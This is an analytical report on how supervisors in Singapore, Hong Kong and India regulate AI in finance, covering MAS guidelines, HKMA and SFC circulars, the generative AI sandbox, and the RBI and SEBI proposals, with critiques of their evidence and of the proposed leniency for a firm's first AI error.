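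Section 5 covers controls from the first design to retirement. In the draft, as summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie in *Singapore*, these included data management, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing before deployment, and monitoring and change control afterwards. The list combines the concerns of FEAT with the older routine for managing models. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS also makes firms answerable for AI that others develop, operate or provide.

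For the broker's chat assistant, these controls might mean that an analyst checks every figure against its source, the firm tests the assistant on old research notes with known errors, and someone repeats the test when the supplier changes the underlying model. This work requires someone with the time and standing to say that the assistant isn't good enough, but it doesn't require advanced mathematics.

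Section 6 covers capability and capacity. A large bank can move people from its model validation team, but the broker has no such team and will have to train someone, hire someone or pay a consultant. If many small firms use the same few consultants, they may have nearly identical policies that have little to do with the AI they use. An inspector could discover this quite easily by asking the broker's staff to explain their own inventory.

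The order of the dates makes sense, since a firm cannot control AI it has not found, but it leaves an odd one-year gap. From October 2027 a firm should know which of its AI uses are the riskiest, but the guidelines do not expect it to have the full set of controls over them until October 2028. During that year MAS could still rely on its binding rules on technology risk and its guidelines on individual accountability, which already apply. A manager who had rated a system as high risk and then done nothing about it would find that hard to defend.

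### What changed between draft and final

The clearest change from the draft is a longer transition period for some sections. MAS had proposed 12 months for everything, and it gave firms' uneven maturity as its reason for a transition, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The final text keeps 12 months for sections 3 and 4 but allows 24 for sections 5 and 6, which require testing tools and skilled staff that probably take the longest to put in place.

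MAS conceded much less on scope. In its response to the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and securities firms in Asia, supported the aims of the guidelines but considered their scope "overly broad" and worried about the burden on internal tools with little impact. The final guidelines still apply to all AI. Xinhua reported that they provide relief for low-risk uses through proportionality, which means that a firm may apply lighter controls where the risk is lower. The firm must still find each tool and rate its risk before deciding that it needs little control, so part of the burden that ASIFMA described remains.

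According to Waystone, the draft would have required a firm with material exposure to AI risk to have a dedicated cross-functional committee, much like the forums that inspectors had seen in the banks. Tan describes the duty in the final text more generally, as effective oversight with clear accountabilities. A bank that set up a committee in response to the draft has no reason to disband it. For a firm with 40 employees, a named director with enough time may work better than a committee of the same people who run the business.

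Sanganeria (2026), in *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, described how the draft would let the Singapore office of a foreign group use its parent's framework instead of writing its own. The parent's location now matters, since an American parent that follows only the Federal Reserve's revised guidance could have a model risk framework that leaves out generative AI and agents. Its Singapore office would have to fill the gap, because MAS covers both.

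Even with these details, Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU AI Act. The Act lists high-risk uses, including scoring individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, and attaches fixed duties to them, while MAS lets firms rate the risk of their own uses. MAS's approach can cover uses nobody had foreseen when the text was written, but it depends on firms rating themselves honestly and on inspectors being willing to disagree with them. Tan reported that MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents, so the text could grow before all of it is in force.

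### The MindForge toolkit

Project MindForge is meant to help firms work out what the guidelines leave open, such as what an inventory looks like or how much testing is enough. MAS and a group of firms started it in mid-2023 to study the risks of generative AI, then widened it to AI in general. The second phase produced two handbooks. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* described the first, a shorter one for executives, as a companion to the proposed guidelines. The longer one, on putting risk management into operation, came out in March 2026 as the core of the toolkit.

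The handbook follows the same order as the guidelines, so a compliance officer can easily find a method for meeting a given expectation. ISCA, the professional body for Singapore's accountants, lists the handbook's four parts as scope and oversight, AI risk management, life cycle management, and "enablers". The enablers are the skills, data and infrastructure that the other three parts depend on. The lawyers Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, single out training, a risk-aware culture and good data management.

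The toolkit also contains case studies from firms in the consortium, as Rajah & Tann Asia noted. Smaller firms will probably find these the most useful part, since they show how others divided the work and where they had trouble. They are weaker as evidence that the methods work, because the firms volunteered and described their own systems, and a bank is unlikely to publish its worst failure. An account of a project that a bank abandoned after validation would be more informative than several accounts of success.

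One objection is that the industry helped write the standard by which MAS will judge it. The consortium's 24 members had an interest in calling their existing practices good, because anything stricter would cost them money. Large firms may also favour methods that smaller rivals cannot afford. Customers, who are harmed when a model wrongly refuses them a loan, have different interests from both groups. Even when everyone acts in good faith, people who have run a process for years tend to regard it as reasonable.

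One argument for the arrangement is that firms have practical knowledge that supervisors lack. MAS does not run a claims department or a trading desk with AI, and an inspector who has never had to keep an inventory up to date may ask for more detail than firms will record. Principles alone can also be hard to apply. It took years of joint work in Veritas to turn FEAT's principle of "fairness" into something a bank could measure. The technology also changes faster than MAS revises its guidelines. The consortium plans to update the toolkit periodically and to set up a working group on AI agents, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit*.

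This defence is a good reason to consult firms but a weaker reason to let them write the text. MAS had inspected several banks in 2024 and could compare them, which no single bank can do. The arrangement is more acceptable because MAS kept control of the guidelines. It drafted them, opened them to public comment and kept their broad scope when the industry complained. ISCA also describes the handbook as aligned with MAS's proposals. At least some of the influence therefore ran from the supervisor to the firms.

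The risk will be greater as inspectors begin to use the handbook. If they accept any bank that follows it, the consortium will in effect have set the standard, but the handbook will remain a tool, as MAS called it, if inspectors sometimes tell a bank that its method was not enough for a particular system. The first inspections after October 2027 should give some indication of which is happening, although MAS publishes few of its findings about individual firms.

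### MAS as a promoter of AI

MAS also wants firms to use more AI. Its founding statute tasks it with growing Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre, as well as acting as central bank and supervisor. It offered S$27 million in grants for AI and data analytics in November 2017, a year before it published FEAT. In July 2024, while its inspectors were reviewing the banks' AI, it committed another S$100 million for quantum computing and AI in finance.

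In June 2026, MAS announced a new body, the Future of Finance Institute, to speed up the adoption of new financial technologies. The institute has since begun work, starting with AI (MAS, *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance*, 2026). On 18 November, MAS and the institute jointly announced initiatives to support the three national AI missions for finance (MAS, 2026).

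A supervisor that also promotes AI may hesitate to criticise a project it has paid for or praised, partly because its inspectors know what their chairman has publicly announced. The problem is less acute when the two aims coincide, as they do for AI that detects fraud, because a system that works badly fails both aims. The aims can conflict over speed, since a promoter wants firms to deploy this year and a validator may need another six months.

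Doing both jobs also has advantages. Firms are more willing to show unfinished work to an authority that might fund it, so MAS can learn about new uses before they reach customers. MAS sometimes does both in one programme. Lim reported that its joint work on safeguards for AI agents is part of BuildFin.ai, an initiative that supports the development and deployment of AI in finance.

MAS is at least willing to publicly discourage some uses of AI. On 19 November, the day after the announcement of the missions, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers at the same festival not to give AI agents the login details of their financial accounts. According to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026), he said there are not yet enough safeguards to ensure that such agents act safely and within their users' instructions. Safe transactions by agents had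 been one of the three missions announced the day before. The warning was easy for MAS to give, however, because it was addressed to consumers and did not require any bank to stop a project.

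## Consumer protection principles and supervised testing: Hong Kong

Hong Kong's financial supervisors have issued most of their AI guidance as circulars, short letters that explain how a firm's existing duties apply to a new technology. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's central banking institution, sends them to banks, and the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) sends them to brokers, fund managers and investment advisers. Since 2024 the HKMA has also run a sandbox, a supervised setting in which banks test generative AI under agreed limits.

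### The two circulars of November 2019

In the third quarter of 2019 the HKMA surveyed banks and found that many were adopting AI or planning to. It responded with two circulars, issued within a week of each other. The first, *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contains twelve principles on managing risk. A bank's board and senior managers are accountable for every decision AI makes. The bank should validate models before use, keep logs that allow an investigation later, check its vendors, and be able to suspend a system promptly and fall back on staff or older processes. The HKMA kept the principles general because it thought rigid requirements might hold back the technology. For instance, it called involving an independent party in validation only "preferable", whereas the American guidance of 2011 made independence central.

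The second circular, the HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics* (2019), came four days later, after banks had said they would welcome guidance on the subject. It covers four areas:

- **Governance.** The bank must understand its own models well enough to explain them. The HKMA accepts "no black-box excuse".
- **Fairness.** Models must comply with discrimination law and must not deny people basic banking services without justification. Where an automated lending decision carries a high risk, a person should be able to step in.
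- **Transparency.** Customers should know before they use a service that AI powers it. They can ask for a review of a decision and for an explanation of the data and factors behind it.
- **Data protection.** The bank must follow the privacy ordinance, and should collect as little data as possible and keep it for as short a time as possible.

Most of these requirements already existed. The circular refers banks to the Code of Banking Practice, the Treat Customers Fairly Charter and the privacy ordinance, which AI services should meet just as conventional services do. However, these older duties were written for human staff and do not specify how often a chatbot may mislead customers before the bank has to withdraw it. Neither circular gives a figure.

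### What the HKMA added for generative AI

By August 2024 banks were using generative AI mainly for internal chatbots and coding. The HKMA expected them to move on to customer chatbots, marketing and automated investment advice. The HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, dated 19 August 2024, extended the 2019 consumer principles to these uses and added new ones. A bank should define the scope of each application so that nobody uses it for anything else, and have a suitable committee consider its effect on customers. It should also tell customers what the model is for and what its limits are.

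The HKMA also expects banks to keep a "human in the loop" during the early stage of deployment, so that a person retains control and makes sure the outputs are accurate and not misleading. An employee can easily read a mortgage letter before it goes out, but checking a chatbot's answers is much harder because it replies in seconds. A bank could restrict the chatbot to a few safe topics, or give it to call-centre staff, who then answer the customer themselves. The circular does not specify when the early stage ends, so a bank and its inspector may well disagree about when it does.

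During the same early stage, customers should be able to opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene, "as far as practicable". If a bank cannot offer this, it should give customers a way to request a review of the decision. A review comes after the event, so a customer who breaks a fixed deposit after a chatbot misstates the penalty has already lost the money. Slow service can also undermine the opt-out, since few customers will choose a person if it means waiting 40 minutes on the telephone.

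### The uses that the SFC treats as high-risk

The SFC issued its circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024, with immediate effect. Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* places the circular and the HKMA's work under a government policy statement on AI in finance issued two weeks earlier. According to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), the SFC generally considers it high-risk to use a language model to give investors or clients investment recommendations, advice or research. This list is not exhaustive, so firms have to look for other uses that could harm clients.

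MAS lets firms rate the risk of their own AI uses, but the SFC has already rated this group of uses as high-risk. If the small broker in the Singapore example sent its AI-drafted research notes to clients in Hong Kong, it would struggle to argue that the risk was low.

The circular has four core principles, on senior management, model risk, cybersecurity and data, and outside providers. The second largely follows the older routine for statistical models, though firms need to separate developers from validators only where practicable. They should also test the whole system from the user's question to the final answer, including any document search or content filter attached to the model. For high-risk uses, Debevoise lists further duties:

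- A person checks the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user.
- The firm tests whether rewording a question, without changing its meaning, changes the answer.
- A client who uses the model directly is told at every interaction, not just once, that it is AI and may be wrong.
- The firm keeps testing the model after launch, even if a person reviews its output.

Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) notes that the SFC may be flexible about human review, depending on the use. A firm that only sets the basic parameters of an off-the-shelf product is exempt from the requirements for model development, but not from those for validation and monitoring. A firm that fine-tunes the model or connects it to its own documents counts as a developer.

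The circular is guidance, but it reminds firms planning high-risk uses of their binding duty under the SFC's Information Rules to notify the SFC of significant changes in their business and services. It also encourages them to discuss their plans with the SFC early. The SFC may therefore learn about an AI adviser before any client does, although a firm could argue that a modest new tool is not a significant change.

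### How the sandbox works

The HKMA launched its generative AI sandbox in August 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology hub. Only a licensed firm can apply, but it may bring a technology company as a partner. Under the HKMA's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2024), the applicant submits an outline of the design, the models it would use, a preliminary risk assessment and details of its partner. The HKMA judges proposals on their innovation, complexity, likely contribution to the industry and fair use of the shared computers. It also favours projects that test many safeguards.

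The HKMA's *Arrangement for the Second Cohort of Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2025) added workshops where banks could meet technology firms and develop ideas. The HKMA also expected every project to include some AI safety work, such as detecting bias or monitoring outputs.

Selected banks run their trials at Cyberport's supercomputing centre. They test tools for managing risk, fighting fraud or serving customers, and the HKMA encourages them to mask personal data. Supervisors comment on the work as it proceeds. Under the latest terms, in the HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026), the supervisor receives progress updates on request and a final report on the results and lessons. The exercise, including preparation and the report, usually takes six to eight months.

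The HKMA publishes the participants' names and a report on what a group learned. Banks in the first group also published factsheets, which the HKMA said did not necessarily represent its views. Admission to the sandbox is not an endorsement, and a bank that wants to launch its tool afterwards must still follow the established procedures for new technology. The published terms do not relax any rule, so the main attractions are free computing and early advice.

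The joint circular, issued on 5 March 2026, renamed the scheme Sandbox++ and opened it to securities firms, insurers, insurance brokers, pension trustees and intermediaries, and issuers of stored-value payment products. The Insurance Authority (IA) and the Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority (MPFA), which supervises compulsory pensions, joined the HKMA and SFC in running it.

| Group | Announced | Proposals | Uses chosen | Financial institutions | Technology partners |
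|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dec 2024 | Over 40 | 15 | 10 banks | 4 |
| Second | Oct 2025 | Over 60 | 27 | 20 banks | 14 |
| First of Sandbox++ | Aug 2026 | Nearly 100 | 36 | 30 | 27 |

The second group was due to start trials in early 2026, according to the HKMA (2025). It was to focus on using one AI system to check another and on fitting AI governance into the three lines of defence. The Sandbox++ group will test AI agents in tasks such as opening accounts, making payments and handling insurance claims. The four supervisors said in the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* that this group's trials would begin later in 2026.

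### What the first group found

The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) reports that banks took 30% to 80% less time to prepare suspicious transaction reports, which they file when they suspect money laundering. The time to process one kind of memo fell from a day to about five minutes. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably and considered more than 70% of the AI's credit assessments valuable as a reference.

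The banks supplied these figures, and the HKMA gives neither sample sizes nor the method of measurement. Marketing-Interactive's *HKMA highlights positive GenAI findings for banks* misreported the 86% of outputs as 86% of users. If a little over 70% of credit assessments were useful, up to 30% were not, and it matters a good deal whether loan officers noticed that those were poor or were misled by them.

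In one experiment, a bank wanted a model to draft suspicious transaction reports. It scored the drafts with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure from 0 to 1 how closely a text's wording matches a reference written by a person. The model scored below 0.02 on both measures when the bank gave it better instructions and a few examples, and above 0.86 after the bank trained it on 1,000 annotated reports. The HKMA concluded that the trained model was a viable aid to investigators.

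The bank had clearly taught the model to write in the expected style, but such high scores probably mean that the reports follow a fairly fixed pattern. A draft can match that pattern and still name the wrong account. Neither measure would penalise that error much, though it is the one that matters most to the police and the account's owner. A better test would count the wrong names, dates and amounts in each draft.

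Some of the problems these banks found are probably the most useful findings for other banks. One bank found that a small trial model for customer questions performed unevenly across languages, so it built matching training sets in English, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese. Another found that its model handled the names of the bank's own products poorly, so it trained the model to write placeholders that other software could fill in from a current database. A third tested its chatbot for bias by asking pairs of questions that differed only in one attribute of the customer, such as age or sex. The HKMA describes how the bank assessed more than 500 results but does not report the findings.

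### What a sandbox can establish

A trial of this kind can show that a tool is feasible, and which of two methods works better on the same data. It is much weaker evidence that the tool is safe for customers, because serious errors may be rare. Suppose a bank puts 500 questions to a chatbot and finds no serious error. If the true error rate were 0.6%, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent questions would be about 5%. The bank can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 0.6%. If customers ask 100,000 questions a month, that still allows up to about 600 serious errors a month. Customers may also ask stranger questions than the testers did.

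Six to eight months is also too short to see some kinds of failure. A credit model's mistakes may take a year or more to appear as defaults, and fraudsters need time to discover what a new system misses. Staff may check drafts carefully during a trial and stop reading them once the tool has been right for months. The joint circular largely acknowledges these limits by describing the trials as exploratory rather than as production-grade deployment.

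The way participants are selected limits the evidence further. Firms volunteer, as they did for the MindForge case studies in Singapore. The supervisors then choose fewer than half of the proposals, and their terms give lower priority to "simpler or commonly adopted cases". That is sensible if the aim is to learn something new, but customers are more likely to meet an ordinary chatbot bought from a vendor than an experimental one. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a typical bank manages the AI it ordinarily uses. They hardly support the HKMA's conclusion that the first group had "conclusively demonstrated" the technology's potential to redefine banking.

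The knowledge the HKMA gains is a better argument for the sandbox. Its Banking Supervision Department handles the applications, so the people who learn from the trials work alongside those who oversee the banks. These staff can see the same problem at several banks and hear about failures before any customer is affected. After watching one bank struggle with product names, for example, an inspector can ask other banks about the same problem.

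The HKMA probably learned more about AI from the sandbox than it would have from ordinary inspections. In 2025 it carried out one on-site examination and nine thematic reviews of model risk management, according to *Banking Stability*, a chapter of its annual report. Examiners may also have encountered AI in their 28 on-site examinations of operational and technology risk, but the sandbox's 15 projects at ten banks still added a lot to what the HKMA knew. This knowledge is most useful if the HKMA uses it to inspect the banks and tools that never entered the sandbox.

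### AI against financial crime

The HKMA's sandbox helps banks that want to try AI, but in financial crime the HKMA goes further and asks banks for their plans to adopt it. Its circular of 22 June, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), states that banks with significant operations in Hong Kong have already submitted implementation plans. They should keep the plans under review and report progress and new uses "when called for". The HKMA held a workshop in November 2025, followed by technical support, and arranged another on AI agents for 23 June 2026. The uses covered so far include matching faces against watch lists and detecting "mule" companies, which pass on criminal money.

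The circular does not order any bank to buy an AI system. However, its signatory heads both enforcement and anti-money-laundering work at the HKMA, which increased its on-site examinations of anti-money-laundering controls from 14 in 2024 to 28 in 2025. A bank that files a plan with that department and then does not act on it will expect to be questioned. In this case, the HKMA influences whether banks use AI as well as how they control it.

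The HKMA has good reasons to push banks to use AI against fraud. Criminals move money within minutes, and no bank has enough staff to check every transaction. The HKMA reports that banks and the police identified more than 3,600 fraud cases in 2025 through real-time monitoring and early intervention, twice as many as in 2024. AI may explain only part of the increase, because banks also gained new powers that year to share information about accounts. Even so, banks and the police identified and intervened in only 8.5% of cases.

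The harm falls on customers flagged by mistake. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to money mules. A system that catches 90% of the mules and wrongly flags only 1% of the other accounts will flag 900 mules and 9,990 innocent customers. More than nine in ten flagged accounts are then innocent, although the system looks accurate. Investigators can clear most of the innocent customers if they have time, but a bank that freezes accounts before investigating will cut thousands of them off from money they may need for rent.

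Customers wrongly flagged for fraud or money laundering have less protection than rejected borrowers. The HKMA's 2019 consumer principles exempt systems that detect these crimes from the duty to explain decisions to customers. The exemption is sensible, since an explanation would tell criminals what to avoid. A customer can still ask for a review, but contesting a decision is hard without knowing the reasons for it. The HKMA could compensate by asking banks how many innocent customers their systems flag and how quickly the banks clear them, but in its June 2026 letter it asked only about progress and new uses.

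## Principles before rules: India

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank and a supervisor of banks and other lenders, asked a committee of mostly outsiders to write its AI principles. The HKMA had written its own, and MAS had written its first ones with an industry committee. The RBI announced its committee in December 2024 and published the committee's report in August 2025. It had already drafted a rule on credit models by then, but it did not issue final guidance on models until 3 December 2026.

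### The FREE-AI committee

FREE-AI stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, chaired the eight-member committee. The other members were a professor from IIT Madras, a fellow of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a senior official of the IT ministry, a technology lawyer, one executive each from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India, and the head of the RBI's FinTech Department.

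The RBI asked its AI committee to assess how widely financial institutions in India and abroad used AI, review how other countries supervised it, identify the risks, and recommend a framework for governing it (RBI, 2025). The committee could propose compliance requirements but could not impose them.

No member of the committee represented customers. The committee listed 19 people and organisations it had met, including Microsoft, Infosys and the State Bank of India, but no consumer organisation. The lack of consumer representation matters most for its proposal on first-time errors.

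### What the surveys found

The RBI ran two surveys in the first half of 2025. Its Department of Supervision sent a short questionnaire to 612 institutions that held close to 90% of the sector's assets. They included banks of all kinds and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend without a banking licence. The FinTech Department sent a longer questionnaire to 76 banks, NBFCs and technology firms, and then interviewed the technology or digital chiefs at 55 of them.

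Only 127 of the 612 institutions surveyed, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI. Among the 171 NBFCs, the figure was 27%. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks used it, and fewer than 10% of the larger ones did. Because the survey counted small lenders and national banks equally, the 20.8% understates the share of customers whose lender uses AI. On the other hand, the RBI counted simple rule-based programs as AI and included institutions that had only one system still in development.

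The institutions reported 583 applications in use or under development. Customer support accounted for 15.6% of them, credit underwriting for 13.7%, sales and marketing for 11.8% and cybersecurity for 10.6%. In the FinTech Department's survey, 67% of respondents were exploring at least one use of generative AI, mostly through experiments such as internal chatbots.

The committee explained the popularity of these four functions partly by their "lower risks", but later in the same report it gave credit underwriting, which accounted for about 80 of the 583 applications, as an example of a high-risk use. The later rating is easier to defend, since a faulty underwriting model can deny people loans for months.

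Controls were thin among the 127 institutions that used or were developing AI:

| Control | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Periodic retraining of models | 37% |
| Checks for bias and fairness | 35% |
| A person in the loop | 28% |
| Monitoring for drift, when new data stop resembling the training data | 21% |
| Audit logs | 18% |
| Tools that explain a model's output | 15% |
| Regular audits | 14% |
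| Real-time monitoring of performance | 14% |

The institutions ran their bias checks only during development, so hardly any were looking for bias in models already making decisions about customers. Some of the low figures are less worrying than they look, because systems that follow fixed rules do not need retraining. But the institutions were answering their own supervisor and had good reason to mention the controls they had, so the true figures are unlikely to be much higher.

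### Seven sutras and 26 recommendations

The committee called its principles "sutras", from the Sanskrit word for thread. Several would be familiar to a bank in Singapore or Hong Kong: AI should be fair, safe and resilient, and firms are accountable for the AI they deploy and should understand its outputs. "People First" gives humans the final say and entitles customers to know when they are dealing with AI. "Trust is the Foundation" is too general for an inspector to check whether a firm complies with it.

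The unusual sutra is "Innovation over Restraint". The committee wrote that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". The sutra settles few cases by itself, because other things are rarely equal, but it does explain why 13 of the report's 26 recommendations are about promoting AI and 13 about controlling its risks.

**Board-approved policies.** Every institution's board should approve an AI policy, as it already does for credit and outsourcing. The policy would cover accountability, risk appetite, customer protection and the model life cycle, and would also apply to off-the-shelf tools that staff use to draft or summarise documents. It would class uses as low risk (such as summarising documents), medium risk (such as a customer chatbot) or high risk (such as credit underwriting or an autonomous system that moves customers' money).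 The institution should review the policy at least once a year.

Only about a third of the institutions surveyed, mainly large banks, had any board-level framework for AI. The committee suggested that industry bodies write a template for small lenders. That would save the lenders money, but a board that adopts the template without reading it will learn nothing about its AI.

The committee modelled its incident reporting on aviation, where people report mistakes so that others can avoid them. Its sample form covers what the AI system was supposed to do, what happened instead, who was affected, whether a vendor was involved and how the firm responded. It also has separate boxes for the dates of the incident and its detection. The gap between these dates could be the most useful information on the form, because it shows how long a faulty system ran unnoticed.

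A firm that discloses an incident fully and corrects it in time should not be penalised merely for reporting it. In the United States, NASA collects pilots' confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the authority that can suspend their licences. Under the committee's plan, the financial regulators would run the scheme themselves, and firms would have to trust their promise not to penalise them for reporting. Firms also cannot report what they have not noticed. A biased credit model keeps running normally, and 14% of institutions monitor performance in real time, so most such failures would probably go unreported.

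**Shared infrastructure and home-grown models.** Small lenders told the RBI that they lacked data, computing power and skilled staff. The committee proposed a public store of financial data, a sandbox for building and testing models, and shared computing that small institutions could rent cheaply. Much like Hong Kong's, the sandbox would not relax any rules. The committee suggested that the RBI consider setting aside ₹5,000 crore (50 billion rupees) initially and another ₹1,000 crore a year for five years, or a little over $1 billion in total.

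The committee also wanted Indian models for finance, offered as a public good. It argued that general-purpose models learn mostly from English and Western text and may work poorly for Indians who speak other languages. Home-grown models would also reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. They need not be large, and one of the committee's examples is a small model that only answers questions about credit risk, in Marathi, for small businesses.

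The case for better language coverage is strong, since a voice service in Marathi could reach people who cannot read a banking app. But if hundreds of lenders adapt the same base model, they may all inherit the same blind spot, a danger the committee called "model herding". The RBI's subsidiaries might also build some of these models, and its inspectors would then have to judge their colleagues' work.

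### Leniency for a first error

The committee's most contentious recommendation is that supervisors should go easy on a firm the first time its AI fails, provided that the firm had taken proper precautions. The reasoning is spread over several parts of the report and runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are probabilistic, so even a careful firm's system will sometimes be wrong.
2. If supervisors punish every error, developers will restrict what their systems can do, and some firms will avoid AI altogether.
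3. Avoiding AI also does harm, because AI could help lenders serve people without a credit history and catch fraudsters who use AI themselves.
4. A firm that tests, audits and reports on its systems has taken reasonable care, and it will disclose failures sooner if disclosure does not bring a penalty.

A first failure should therefore not automatically trigger full supervisory action, and the firm should have a chance to fix the problem. The precautions include incident reports, root-cause analysis, independent audits and regular red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This leniency would not cover repeated breaches, gross negligence or failure to correct known problems.

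The first premise is true, but it does not distinguish AI from older methods. A conventional scorecard also produces probabilities, and loan officers make mistakes, yet supervisors have managed both without a special policy on first errors. The second premise is an empirical claim, and the RBI's surveys give it only modest support. The barriers to AI that firms cited were a shortage of talent, high costs, poor data, too little computing power and legal uncertainty. Only the last has much to do with supervisors, and clear rules would address it at least as well as leniency. Most respondents to the FinTech Department's survey in fact asked for a regulatory framework. (The report gives their number as 68 and their share as 85%, which do not match for a sample of 76.)

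The obvious objection is that the errors harm customers. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications for small loans each month, and a faulty update makes its model wrongly reject 2% of them. If the lender takes six months to notice, it will have turned away 12,000 people. The supervisor would count this as one first-time error. Most of the 12,000 will never learn of it, and some will have borrowed from a moneylender at a much higher rate.

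The committee replied that customer protection was "non-negotiable" and that the firm must compensate customers for any loss, even when the supervisor imposes no penalty. It also wanted customers to be able to reach a person and contest a decision. These remedies work well for a visible loss, such as a payment sent to the wrong account, but poorly for the rejected applicants, who would have to find out that the model was at fault and then estimate what they lost by not getting the loan. If 1% of the 12,000 applicants complained, the lender would deal with 120 cases.

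The objection is even stronger for another recommendation, that regulators lower compliance expectations for AI that brings poor or first-time borrowers into the financial system. The committee had in mind loans under ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees, or somewhat over $1,000), and it wanted to keep basic safeguards and prevent predatory lending. But these borrowers are among the least able to challenge a bank.

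Leniency would be easier to defend if a firm had to earn it by finding and compensating everyone affected without waiting for complaints. The committee's text allows for such a condition but does not state it. Supervisors can already choose a warning over a fine. A published policy would make that choice more predictable, which should encourage firms to report, but a firm's lawyers could also cite it when the supervisor thinks a first error deserves a penalty.

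### From credit models to all models

A year before the committee reported, the RBI had taken a more traditional approach. Its draft circular of 5 August 2024, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, covered any quantitative method used for credit decisions, including choosing borrowers, pricing loans and estimating losses. The RBI proposed to issue the circular under its statutory powers over banks and other lenders, which would have made it binding.

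Much of the Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) proposal followed the 2011 American guidance on model risk. Each lender would need a board-approved policy, a model inventory, and independent validation of every model before use, after material changes and at least once a year. Outcomes would have to be "consistent, unbiased, explainable and verifiable". A lender that bought a model would remain accountable for it and would have to get enough documentation from the vendor to understand how it worked. The RBI could also send its own experts to validate a lender's models, including bought ones, and contracts with vendors would have to allow this.

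The draft required a board committee to approve every credit model and every later change to its inputs or assumptions. A bank that adjusted each of its 50 models twice a year would have sent its directors 100 changes a year, and they would probably have approved most of them without reading them. The rules would apply to new models within three months, and lenders would have only six months to validate existing ones.

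The RBI did not finalise that draft. On 24 June 2026 it published a new one, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), which covered all models and explicitly included AI. Lenders would now sort models into risk tiers, and only the riskier ones would need approval from the board's risk committee. A lender could not lower an important model's risk rating because the model was simple, according to the *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) by the Data Security Council of India, an industry body.

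ThePrint (2026) reported that the draft called for ways to override or switch off AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements". The Star's *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) reported that customer-facing generative AI would need extra cybersecurity controls. Firms would also have to tell customers when AI drives financial decisions, according to DSCI (2026).

The final guidance followed on 3 December. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), high-risk models need approval from the board's risk committee, and firms should review their risk tiers at least once a year. They should arrange independent validation of purchased models even if the vendor supplies a certificate. People must be able to intervene in, override, suspend or deactivate an AI system. Firms should also guard against staff trusting AI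 systems too readily or becoming too tired to check them. Few earlier documents in the region address this problem so directly.

The guidance applies to every kind of bank the RBI supervises, including small co-operatives, and to NBFCs of all sizes. The 2024 draft was addressed to much the same lenders but covered only credit models, whereas the new guidance covers models of every kind. The new guidance may have less legal force, however. The RBI (2026) described the June draft as setting out "holistic and broad regulatory expectations", and it kept the word "guidance" for the final text. This wording suggests a supervisory expectation of the kind MAS issues, rather than the binding circular proposed in 2024.

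### SEBI's shorter route

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises brokers, fund managers and stock exchanges. Since 2019, it has required firms to report the AI systems they use. In February 2025, it amended its regulations to make any firm that uses AI solely responsible for the security and integrity of investors' data, the AI output it relies on, and compliance with the law. This applies whether the firm built or bought the tool, even if it uses it only a little.

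If a broker's chatbot recommends an unsuitable fund, the broker cannot defend itself to SEBI by blaming the vendor for training it badly. The rule is short and binding, with no exception for a first error. It does not necessarily conflict with the FREE-AI committee's proposal, which also kept firms responsible for their AI and asked for leniency only in the penalty. The rule does not specify how much testing is enough or who should do it.

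SEBI published a consultation paper in June 2025 to fill this gap. It proposed that firms put suitably skilled senior managers in charge of AI, test models in a separate environment before use, keep monitoring them afterwards, and check them for bias. Firms would tell clients about AI that directly affects them, for instance in investment advice or portfolio management, while purely internal tools would face lighter requirements. The proposals would not be binding until SEBI turned them into a circular or regulation.

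### What has been adopted

The Indian documents are easy to confuse, because the press tends to call all of them "norms" or "guidelines".

| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 | SEBI circular on reporting AI systems | Binding rule |
| Aug 2024 | RBI circular on credit models | Draft, later replaced |
| Feb 2025 | SEBI regulation on responsibility for AI | Binding rule |
| June 2025 | SEBI paper on responsible use of AI | Proposal |
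| Aug 2025 | FREE-AI report | Recommendations to the RBI and others |
| June 2026 | RBI guidance on all models | Draft, final in December |
| July 2026 | RBI framework for data governance | Draft |
| Dec 2026 | RBI guidance on all models | Final guidance |

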